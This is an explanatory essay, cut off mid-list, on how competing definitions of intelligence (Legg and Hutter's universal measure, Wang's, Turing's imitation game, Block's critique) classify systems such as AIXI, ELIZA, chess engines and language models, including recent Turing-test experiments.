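# How AI systems are classified under competing definitions of intelligence, and why the results differ

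## From a definition of intelligence to a verdict on a machine

A definition of machine intelligence states what a system must do or be to count as intelligent, in terms that apply to more than humans. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many such definitions, which disagree about particular machines. The clearest case is AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the best expected outcome across them all. It needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence so that AIXI gets the highest possible score, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) says that AIXI could therefore be called the most intelligent agent.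 *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI is not intelligent under this definition because its computation is unlimited.

Both definitions appear in Legg and Hutter (2007). *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter concluded that many of these make the same point in different words. In most of them, intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, is related to success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. Their own definition summarises these features as an ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". The definitions are similar, but less so than Legg and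 Hutter suggest. Wang's definition also concerns a system adapting to its environment, yet his and theirs lead to opposite verdicts on AIXI.

Surveying professionals has not settled the matter. In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Monett and Lewis (2018) reported first results from the AGISI survey of professionals, "Defining (machine) Intelligence", which they hoped would produce a unified message on what the field is trying to build. A year later, Wang wrote that the survey had identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence, but still found no widely accepted definition of AI in the field.

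Researchers can also agree on the criteria for intelligence and still disagree about which machines meet them. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete survey answers from 303 researchers, mostly Western academics, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the ten criteria offered, respondents most often chose generalisation (86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%), followed by knowledge acquisition (79%). Support for the top three did not differ significantly by research field or career stage, but views on whether the language models of the time were intelligent did. Only 29% of all respondents agreed that they were, compared with about 56% of students, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. The disagreement must arise partly because a criterion such as "successfully handling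 new types of data and situations" leaves open how new the situations have to be and how much success is enough.

### What has to be fixed first

Many formal definitions start from the same picture. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, which is a number for how good the agent's present situation is. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses, before they settle, whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 (both coins) for a correct guess and $0 for a wrong one. In the formal version, the agent is a rule, π, that gives a probability for each possible next action, given the history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment, μ, is a rule of the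 same kind for the next observation and reward. Neither rule is restricted in how it works inside, so π can be an algorithm or a person pressing buttons.

Suppose two programs guess how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and each earns a dollar for a correct guess. One always guesses 1. The other counts the heads over many rounds and changes its guess when the coins look biased. With fair coins, one head shows in half of all rounds and two heads in a quarter, so the constant program averages 50 cents a round, and no program can average more. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads show in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. The constant program then averages 32 cents a round, while the counting program averages 64 cents once it has seen enough rounds to switch its guess to 2. Whether the counting program is more intelligent depends on choices that the wording of a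 definition often leaves open.

The most obvious choice is which range of tasks to test. If the test contains only fair coins, the constant program can never lose, and the counting program may fall slightly behind when a chance streak skews its predictions. If the test includes biased coins, the counting program does better. The same problem arises on a larger scale with current AI benchmarks. Molina (2026) observes in *What Is an Intelligent System?* that combining several benchmarks into one index requires deciding which tasks to include and how much each one counts, and that there is no consensus on either decision.

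When agents are scored matters just as much. *Universal Intelligence* compares an agent that finds a reward of 0.9 per cycle almost at once with an agent that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every cycle. After 100 cycles, their totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on. Scoring the agents before and after that point therefore ranks them in opposite orders, though both measurements are correct.

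The verdict also depends on how much experience and computation the system may use. The counting program needs a series of rounds to distinguish a biased coin from bad luck, so a test of three rounds would hide its advantage. The definitions treat computation differently. Ray Kurzweil's entry in the collection centers intelligence on the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter's definition does not consider how much computation an agent uses, although an agent that learns from fewer observations will still tend to score higher.

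Classifying a system also requires deciding where it begins and ends. The constant program plays fair coins perfectly because its programmer knew the odds, so the credit may belong to the programmer rather than the program. The boundary between agent and environment is also hard to draw. *Universal Intelligence* places the reward in the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum, but it concedes that a separate goal system between the two would be more accurate. Molina adds the user as a third party. With a self-driving car, the passenger sets the destination, the car is the agent and the road network is the environment. Where to draw these boundaries is a practical question for software assembled from many parts, because a model, its tools and the person correcting its mistakes can all contribute to one result.

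The last step is to set a threshold, if there is to be one. Hutter holds that intelligence comes in degrees and that any cut-off is arbitrary, so he prefers a measure to a yes-or-no definition. Wang also accepts degrees but still wants a threshold that excludes ordinary computer programs. One objection to degrees is that different kinds of cognition may not fit on a single scale. Højer and colleagues took this into account when they designed their questions.

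### Kinds of verdict

A verdict is the result of applying a definition to a system, and it can take several forms. Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, gives a yes or a no. One company proposed grading conversational programs with methods developed for children's language, which would assign each program a level in the form of an age. Legg and Hutter's measure gives a single numerical score that does not depend on how other agents perform. The proposed Turing Ratio compares systems in pairs, much as chess ratings do, and ranks them. In some cases there is no verdict because the definition does not apply. A chess engine, for example, cannot read a typed question, so the test's designer has to specify whether it has failed the imitation game or never taken part, and designers often haven't done so.

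A definition can also assign a verdict that nobody can compute. Legg and Hutter's score depends on the length of the shortest program that generates each environment, and no algorithm can find that length in general. They defend this by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although no one can check for every possible regularity. If they defined it instead by a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. The analogy is a good argument against defining intelligence as success on a particular benchmark. But any figure for a real machine is an estimate from a finite sample of tasks, and different samples can give different estimates. Of the researchers Højer and colleagues questioned, 62% thought that no adequate test of intelligence exists.

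### Working definitions and Carnap's requirements

Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions, which people often confuse. A dictionary definition describes how speakers already use a word, which surveys can establish. A working definition prescribes a use. A researcher proposes it to guide research or measurement, and others may or may not adopt it. Dictionary definitions are poor tests of whether a machine is intelligent. The Compact Oxford defines intelligence as "the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills", which is unobjectionable in general but unclear when applied to a language model that acquired all its knowledge in training and has not changed since. A working definition has to specify whether past acquisition counts or only a present ability to acquire more, because a record of ordinary usage cannot settle that.

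A working definition is a proposal, so unlike a report of how people use a word, it cannot be true or false, but it can be better or worse. To compare definitions, Wang draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with the word "probability" in 1950. Carnap wanted to replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, and required the replacement to be similar to the original concept, exact, fruitful and simple.

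Similarity rules out definitions of intelligence that are too narrow or too broad. A definition that an ordinary human being fails is about something else. A definition that only humans could ever satisfy is too narrow, since people talk sensibly about intelligence in animals and possible extraterrestrials, and one that admits a list-sorting program is too broad. A definition need not cover every use of the word, and Wang ignores the commercial habit of calling any improved product intelligent.

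An exact definition of intelligence cannot rely on terms such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless the author defines them first. If intelligence is a matter of degree, the definition should also offer guidance on how to determine that degree. Wang prefers formal definitions for this reason, but cautions that mathematics still needs interpretation. For example, the axioms of probability are precise, yet people still dispute what a probability is.

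A dictionary definition lacks fruitfulness. A fruitful definition gives builders a goal and identifies which features of human intelligence they must reproduce and which they can leave out. Wang also values simplicity, because a simpler concept is easier to use. Simplicity in this sense requires only that a few essential features account for many of the others, so intelligence itself can still be a complex process.

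Wang acknowledges that the four requirements conflict. A definition may gain exactness but lose similarity. The overall judgement is something like a weighted sum, with each researcher choosing the weights, so two people could agree on how well every definition meets every requirement and still choose different definitions. Carnap's list is therefore useful for locating a disagreement and ruling out definitions that do badly on all four requirements, but it cannot settle the choice between two good ones.

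### The comparison systems

Applying the definitions to seven artificial systems, with an adult human as the reference, shows most of the ways the definitions differ. The systems vary in what they can do, how they do it and whether they keep learning.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. His example was the lookup table, an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible course of a conversation of limited length and answers by finding the right entry. It converses as well as a person but doesn't learn or work anything out, so definitions based only on behaviour classify it differently from definitions that consider internal processing.

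ELIZA is a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It picks out keywords in what the user types, turns them into a reply by fixed rules, and does not learn. Users still credited it with understanding, and the tendency to read knowledge and insight into a simple chatbot is now called the ELIZA effect. ELIZA is a useful test of any definition of intelligence that relies on human impressions.

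A chess engine such as IBM's Deep Blue searches through possible continuations and picks the most promising move, but it does not learn during play. *Universal Intelligence* points out that if the rules of chess changed, the world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. How a definition classifies Deep Blue therefore shows how much weight it gives to great skill in one narrow field.

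AIXI learns from every observation and reward by updating the probability it assigns to each possible world. It is the extreme case of a system that maximizes performance without regard to the resources it uses.

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is Wang's own program and nearly the opposite of AIXI. It stores beliefs with varying degrees of evidence, combines them using general rules of inference, and divides its limited time among competing tasks, so it may handle the same task differently on another day. It starts with hardly any skills and never stops learning. A new NARS will therefore rank very low under a definition based on present abilities, but may rank high under one based on how a system learns.

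The frozen language model is a network that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a passage. Its internal settings, called weights, no longer change, and it has no tools or stored memory. It can use what the user tells it within a conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards. This combination of very broad knowledge and no lasting way to add to it was rare when most of the older definitions were written.

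The language-model agent is the same model inside a program that gives it tools, a stored memory and repeated attempts at a task. The weights don't change, but the agent can write down what it finds and use it later, so the whole system learns in a sense that the model alone does not. If a definition classifies the two differently, the difference must come from the added parts, so comparing them is a good test of where the definition draws the boundary of the system. Intuition doesn't help much here. When Højer and colleagues asked which entities on a list were intelligent, slightly fewer respondents chose agentic systems than language models without the additions, and more chose ants than either.

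The word "intelligence" was first used to describe adult humans, who learn throughout life with limited time and fallible memories. Under Carnap's requirement of similarity, a definition that misclassified them would be suspect regardless of how it classified machines.

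## Passing for human in conversation

The oldest test of AI compares a machine with an adult human in conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it as a game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), because he thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think".

### The imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and must say which is which, knowing them only as X and Y. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place. The machine therefore has to match the man's success rate. If he fools interrogators in 30 games out of 100, the machine must do the same.

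In most later versions of Turing's test, a machine and a person compete to pass for human. Many also borrow a threshold from elsewhere in Turing's paper, where he expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. According to *Who are you?* (2026), that figure is part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test's criterion.

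Typed conversation hides voices and faces but can cover any subject. Turing's sample questions include a chess problem, a request for a sonnet and the sum 34957 + 70764, which the player answers after 30 seconds with 105621 instead of the correct 105721. A machine that added instantly and correctly would reveal that it was not human, so playing well can mean hiding an ability. Turing recognized that a machine might lose because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but said that it need not trouble anyone if some machine could play the game satisfactorily. Passing is thus sufficient but not necessary for thinking, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

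### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025), reported the first three-party experiment in which interrogators could not pick out the human. Their later paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), gives the fullest account. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system simultaneously on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. After exclusions there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

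The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave facts about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also described a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

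| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Games won overall | Win rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 | 73% (67–78) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 | 56% (50–62) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 | 38% (30–47) |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 | 35% (28–44) |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 | 23% (17–31) |
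| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 | 21.6% (15–30) |

The ranges are calculated from the number of games as if the games were independent. But each interrogator played several, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. Both models passed with the persona in both groups. With the minimal prompt, both failed among the undergraduates but passed among the Prolific participants. This rule makes a small study easier to pass, because a real difference is harder to detect in fewer games. GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt passed with a win rate of 42% over 76 games. Under the 30% threshold taken from Turing's forecast, both models would pass overall without a persona.

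The 73% is a strange result for a test of indistinguishability, because an interrogator who reversed every choice would have found the human in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

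### The near tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o

Jones and Bergen report overall win rates of 23% for ELIZA and 21% for GPT-4o. With so few games, the true gap could be anything from about 12 points in ELIZA's favour to about 8 in GPT-4o's, so the results don't show that ELIZA is the better imitator. But the test did not distinguish ELIZA, a set of keyword rules from the 1960s, from a language model that can discuss almost any subject. Jones and Bergen had found a similar result in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), with ELIZA at 22% and the language model GPT-3.5 at 20%.

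Many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4o scored low largely because of its instructions. In an earlier test with a single witness per game, people judged GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time when it was given a persona. GPT-4.5 also doubled its win rate with a different prompt and the same weights. A win rate therefore cannot serve as a scale of intelligence, since systems with very different abilities can score the same, and the same system can get very different scores.

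Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they were based on a witness not knowing something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks alone don't explain the models' wins, because a machine has to seem more human than a real person the interrogator is questioning at the same time. This is a fair reply as far as social fluency goes, since ELIZA uses plenty of tricks and interrogators still identified it as the machine in more than three-quarters of its games.

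### Longer games, other judges

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that passing the test shows only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the game. Jones and Bergen partly answered this by running 396 15-minute games with new Prolific participants. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56% despite the extra time, while ELIZA fell to 17%. As *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) points out, the study could not show whether GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 because of the change of model or the longer games. It also cites another three-player experiment with a contrasting result, so the outcome may depend on details of the design.

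Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English because its training data contains less Finnish. They let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt, so a persona written by a researcher can't explain the result. The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final judgements, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed, but 36 games are too few to rule out that Finnish judges in general would be right about twice as often as wrong.

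Judges who based their decisions on language, especially colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, whereas those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did better. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the game tests whether a player can pass as a member of a particular social world, and that the outcome depends on the judges as well as the player. Earlier research with the same kind of game found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had difficulty passing as majority Finns, though this difficulty is not evidence about their intelligence.

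Results also depend on whether the conversation is written or spoken. *Human or Machine?* (2026) used spoken dialogues, and human judges classified about 73% of them correctly. Turing had excluded voices to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones.

More capable language models may well be better mimics in general, even if a contest to seem human rewards slang and ignorance. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) had models imitate one another instead of people, with 50 to 80 trials for each pair. The resulting ranking broadly matched the models' ranking on ordinary benchmarks.

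### Block's lookup table

Block thinks the definition would fail even with better judges. He objects to making intelligence depend on judges at all, since they may reject an intelligent machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. So he first improves Turing's definition by defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might type. He specifies a capacity rather than a tendency so that an intelligent machine that pretends to be stupid still qualifies.

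Block's lookup table meets even the repaired definition. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. A large team of programmers could in principle list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine never runs out of sensible replies within the hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any cleverness in its replies, such as a pun, came from the programmers.

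The argument depends on the premise that such a machine is not intelligent, which a determined behaviourist can reject. Block supports the premise with the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant until people learn his method and stop giving him credit. The ordinary concept of intelligence already included how someone produces a performance, so people can withdraw the credit without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

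By Block's own figures, the table would be too large to build. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing only one reply to each thing the interrogator might type still leaves about 10^750 entries. Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim.

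The reply defends the test better than it defends the definition. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) announces a paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass. If so, any real machine that passes a long, open conversation must produce its replies in some other way, and passing is good evidence of intelligence even though intelligence does not consist in passing. Passing a short game is weaker evidence. Block notes that a machine only has to match ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a modest store of replies combined with ELIZA's tricks might be enough. ELIZA's own results suggest that the tricks would add little.

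The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed adding a requirement that the system give sensible replies without an exponential explosion in the search for them. Block thinks this concedes that behavior alone is not enough, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds the requirement ambiguous. If postponing the explosion is enough, some version of his table may qualify. If the system has to avoid it altogether, humans may not qualify, since brains may also only postpone it.

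### Requiring the right internal process

Block's own requirement is minimal. He rules out extremely simple processing such as lookup, and says that intelligence needs some "richness" that he cannot specify. He does not require humanlike processing, and would count Martians who talked and behaved like people as intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours.

*Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a much more demanding three-step test proposed by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the computer scientist Marco Ragni. The examiner first asks a model whether "Ann is intelligent" implies that she is intelligent or rich, or both. Logic permits the inference, but most people reject it. If the model also rejects it, the examiner asks why. If the explanation resembles a human one, the examiner inspects the source code for parts that simulate human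 thinking, such as separate systems for quick and deliberate inference. Block's Martians could fail this last step. It is also hard to apply to language models, because training produces numerical weights rather than labelled components that an examiner can look up. Two people can therefore agree that the internal process matters and still classify the same machine differently.

### Rapaport's defence of Turing

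In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport thinks that Turing meant the game as a way of judging a machine, not of detecting an inner property. The result depends on the judge, much as the result of a cooking competition depends on the judges' tastes and does not establish who the best chef is. People judge one another by what they say, without examining their brains. A judge who sees only typed output should judge a machine the same way, regardless of how it passes.

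Rapaport accepts that verdicts will then vary with the judge. "Credulous" judges, who chat casually, have already accepted language models as intelligent. "Incredulous" judges, typically experts who probe for weaknesses, have not, and Rapaport sides with them. He answers Block's complaint about gullible judges by agreeing with it. The verdict on Block's lookup table would also depend on the judge. Rapaport quotes Turing's 1948 remark that one man may see intelligence in an object where another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, does not. A judge who opened Block's machine would be in the second man's position.

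The defence weakens when Rapaport lists what an incredulous judge should require. Several items, such as initiative or memory of earlier exchanges, could show up in conversation. But he also discounts the inferences that language models seem to make because no reasoning module produces them, and he wants knowledge stored as beliefs about the world, not just an ability to predict sentences that look like knowledge. A judge limited to typed output cannot check either requirement. By requiring a particular internal process, Rapaport moves closer to Block than he intends. His account is more convincing about how people will come to treat machines than about which machines are intelligent.

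### Verdicts on the comparison systems

| System | Imitation game | Block's exclusion of very simple processing |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Passes, up to the length it has stored | Not intelligent |
| ELIZA | Fails | Not intelligent |
| Chess engine | Fails or gets no verdict | Not excluded |
| AIXI | No verdict | Not excluded |
| NARS | Fails unless someone first teaches it to converse | Not excluded |
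| Frozen language model | Passes with a persona, mixed results without | Not excluded |
| Language-model agent | Probably the same as its model | Not excluded |
| Adult human | Sets the standard | Intelligent |

"Not excluded" is as far as Block's requirement goes, because he never says what would be sufficient.

The chess engine could solve the chess problem among Turing's sample questions if someone entered the position, but it could not read the question, however well it played. Turing did not make passing the test necessary for intelligence, so failing it or getting no verdict does not show that the engine lacks intelligence.

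Turing admitted only digital computers to his test, including imaginary ones with unlimited storage. This rule excludes AIXI, because no digital computer can carry out its full calculation. Even if it were admitted, AIXI would imitate a human only if doing so earned it reward.

A new NARS cannot converse in English. It might learn to, but learning too slow to show in the conversation does not count in the game.

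The language-model agent has little use for tools or stored notes in five minutes of small talk. Tools and notes could matter more if the agent could study its target beforehand. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* let models query the model they were imitating. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly distinguishable from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 without this access and almost indistinguishable with it, although the access made some other imitations worse.

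Adult humans pass by definition because people set the standard, but individual people often lose. People won only 27% of games against GPT-4.5 when it was given a persona.

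## Reward earned across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measures an agent on every task that a computer could in principle set, rather than by comparison with people. The agent's score is the reward it can expect across all of these tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

### Building the formula

An agent π in an environment μ receives a reward in every cycle. Its value V in that environment is the total reward it can expect over an unlimited future. This total could be infinite, so researchers usually discount later rewards, for example by multiplying each one by 0.95 for every cycle of delay. A reward of 0.7 then counts as about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred away. *Universal Intelligence* rejects this solution because an agent with that discount would not plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and some tasks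 need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

The set of admitted environments, E, contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments may involve chance, as with a coin toss, where a program can assign heads a probability of one half even though it cannot predict the result. Legg and Hutter consider this the largest reasonable set, and point out that a computer could, in this sense, simulate every law of standard physics.

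Because E is infinite, its members cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, so that an agent will do best on average if it follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests reward the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is the correct answer on such tests, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58.

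Kolmogorov complexity, K, makes "simple" exact. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine, which must be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. For an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that picks μ out of a numbered list of all computable environments. Each additional bit halves the weight, which is therefore 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

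Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Adding up the results is only one way to combine them across many environments. The weights also depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. For example, an environment with very intricate observations is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, however, because under the "no free lunch" theorem all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter avoid that result only because their weights are unequal. The objection therefore leaves open which weights to use instead.

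### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 8 bits. A specialist earns the maximum reward in the most complex one and almost nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
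| C | 8 | 0.00391 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.032 | 0.171 |

The generalist scores much higher. The specialist's perfect result in C adds only 0.004 to its total, less than a sixth of what its poor result in A adds.

### Why AIXI comes first and nobody can compute the scores

An agent's universal intelligence is the total reward it can expect when placed in a randomly drawn environment without being told which one. Each environment μ is drawn with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and if these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder counts as zero reward. AIXI starts with these same probabilities as its beliefs and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, so no agent can have higher universal intelligence.

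AIXI ranks first because of how Legg and Hutter built the measure. They derived it from an earlier ranking that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations, so the result is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. AIXI also doesn't win in every environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man offers a player twenty $10 notes one at a time, and the player gets each note by answering "Yes". After twelve rounds any sensible player will keep saying "Yes", but the man shoots anyone who says it in the thirteenth. A player who missed the pattern might survive. Agents score well under the measure by doing what succeeds on average, given what they could have known.

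Nobody can calculate the scores exactly. Establishing K(μ) requires proving that no program shorter than the one already found produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. A search can keep finding shorter programs but cannot in general confirm that it has found the shortest.

### Changing the reference machine

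Changing the reference machine adds to any K at most the length of the interpreter that the new machine needs to run the old machine's programs. For this reason, *Universal Intelligence* describes K as nearly independent of the machine. But the weights are powers of 2, so a difference of six bits in K changes a weight by a factor of 64.

In the example, six bits are enough to reverse the result. Suppose that on another universal machine A has a complexity of 8 bits, B still has 5 and C has 2. The specialist now scores 0.254, while the generalist still scores 0.171, although each agent earns the same reward in each environment as before. Real interpreters are usually much longer than six bits, so the guarantee allows far larger changes in weight.

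Researchers who study Kolmogorov complexity generally treat the choice of machine as insignificant because, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, their theorems hold for every universal machine. That is reasonable for pure prediction, because changing the machine alters the total number of wrong predictions only by a constant, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A predictor sees the correct answer after each guess, whatever it guessed, so experience corrects a bad start. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and may never try the action that would show it was wrong.

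Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used this difference to show how badly the measure can go wrong. They take any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and design an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of environments as long as the agent keeps to the policy, but gives no further reward after a single departure. On a suitable reference machine, this environment has more weight than all the others combined. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It cannot test whether departing really ends all reward without departing, so it continues to expect that outcome. Leike and Hutter call these initial beliefs a dogmatic prior.

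An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible universal intelligence when the measure uses a different machine. If the prior makes it predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, it does worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter show that changing the measure instead can also give AIXI a low score. The changed measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment with no reward after the action AIXI takes first and the maximum reward after any other. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost the maximum on some reference machine. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, therefore concluded with Leike that it is a relative theory of intelligence, because AIXI is the most intelligent agent only when the measure uses the same machine as AIXI does.

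### Looking for a natural machine

The usual reply is that such machines are contrived. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and found that natural choices hardly changed the ranking of the simple agents they considered. They suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine itself. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory general test of whether a machine is natural.

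Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural universal machines by considering how easily universal machines simulate one another. He hoped this would yield a stable distribution that favored the most natural ones, but no such distribution exists. Another proposal is to accept a machine only if there are short interpreters in both directions between it and a trusted machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the trusted machine. Their figures also suggest that the requirement would be too weak. Suppose a dogmatic machine makes AIXI follow a fixed policy, the dogma, whenever it expects a reward above 0.001. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine then takes about ten additional bits. In the other direction, the interpreter needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine and the policy. A machine with a dogma as simple as doing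 nothing could therefore qualify unless the limit on interpreter length were very strict.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a code for describing other machines, and suggests that a natural code is easier to defend than a natural machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe as the reference machine. A message's complexity would then be the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. This would remove the arbitrary choice of machine but tie the measure to the physics of one universe.

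*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to make it too. They would then add any further knowledge to the calculations separately, so that everyone could see its effect. This is the most practical of the proposals, and it would make scores comparable between laboratories. But agreeing on a machine does not show that the agent ranked first is more intelligent. If researchers had agreed on the second machine in the example, they would all have ranked the specialist first.

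### A test made of random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) replaces the infinite sum with a random sample. Its test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), generates random programs in BF, an eight-symbol programming language, and uses each one as an environment. In every cycle, the program reads the agent's actions, then writes a reward (between −100 and +100) and an observation. The test does not need K, because each additional bit in a program already halves its chance of being drawn.

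Legg and Veness added an instruction to BF that writes a random symbol, so that some environments would involve chance. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

They tested six kinds of agent:

- Random picks its actions at random.
- Freq usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
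- Q(0) is the simplest form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) is a more general form of Q-learning.
- HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate.
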